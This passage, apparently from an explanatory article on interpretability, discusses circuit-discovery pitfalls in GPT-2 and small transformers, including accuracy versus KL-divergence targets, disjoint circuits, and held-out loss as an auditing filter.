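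A simpler safeguard is to require the circuit to match the original model's predictions, not just to get the answer right. Haider and colleagues compared several searches on the name task in GPT-2. Two of them found circuits with similar accuracy (95.2% and 93.1%) but very different KL divergences from the full model (0.17 and 6.69). Both would have met an accuracy target. Haider and colleagues' own search penalises this divergence. It also replaces discarded nodes with their values on a corrupted input, because they think zero and mean ablation may lead a search to a new solution.

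### Different sets that reach the same target

Two circuits with almost entirely different parts can both perform a task perfectly. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits on the name task in GPT-2, penalizing the reuse of connections from an earlier result. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two.

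Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally supports the task in many ways at once. The search may instead have created some of these solutions. Their method relies on zero ablation and extends the one that had a KL divergence of 6.69 in Haider and colleagues' comparison.

The paper's figures suggest that a circuit behaves differently alone than inside the network. Removing the first circuit and keeping every other connection reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections shared by both circuits are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with what the second circuit can do alone. Removing only those 96 from the full network would help distinguish between the two explanations.

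Small details of the search can also change the result. Circuits in the 90%-sparse distilled model appeared 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's when Zhang presented images sorted by class, but 1.46 points larger when the images were shuffled.

An auditor can still use a loss target to find candidates, but should run the search several times with different random seeds. The auditor should then test the components that appear in most of the results in the full pruned network, on inputs that the search didn't use. Appearing in only one result is weak evidence that the network relies on a component, and a component that appears in none may still be a backup.

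### Loss as a first filter

A large rise in held-out loss when a component is ablated is enough reason to short-list it for auditing. Excluding components because the rise is small is riskier, but it can work if the auditor also ablates all the excluded components together.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example on a large scale. The researchers rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which describes the direct effect of one unit on another. They scored each weight by how much it affects the model's predictions,

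$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit therefore scores zero. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Since those weights were all missing at once, they can't have been covering for one another in any way that mattered much to the average loss.

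The size of a weight was a much less reliable guide than its score. For the token "IN", the largest weight to an output token favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. By contrast, the vast majority of the highest-scoring weights improved predictions. But the filter still left a long list, because 15% of the virtual weights is about 50 million.

Held-out loss alone is therefore an adequate first filter if the auditor cares about ordinary text like the test text and confirms that removing all the rejected components together does little damage. It is not adequate for a rare behaviour. In the seven-component example, removing F and G together would raise the general loss by only 0.0101 nats, so the auditor would reject both, even though removing F would raise the loss by 4 nats on inputs for the behaviour of concern. The auditor should repeat the joint ablation on those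 inputs before rejecting anything.
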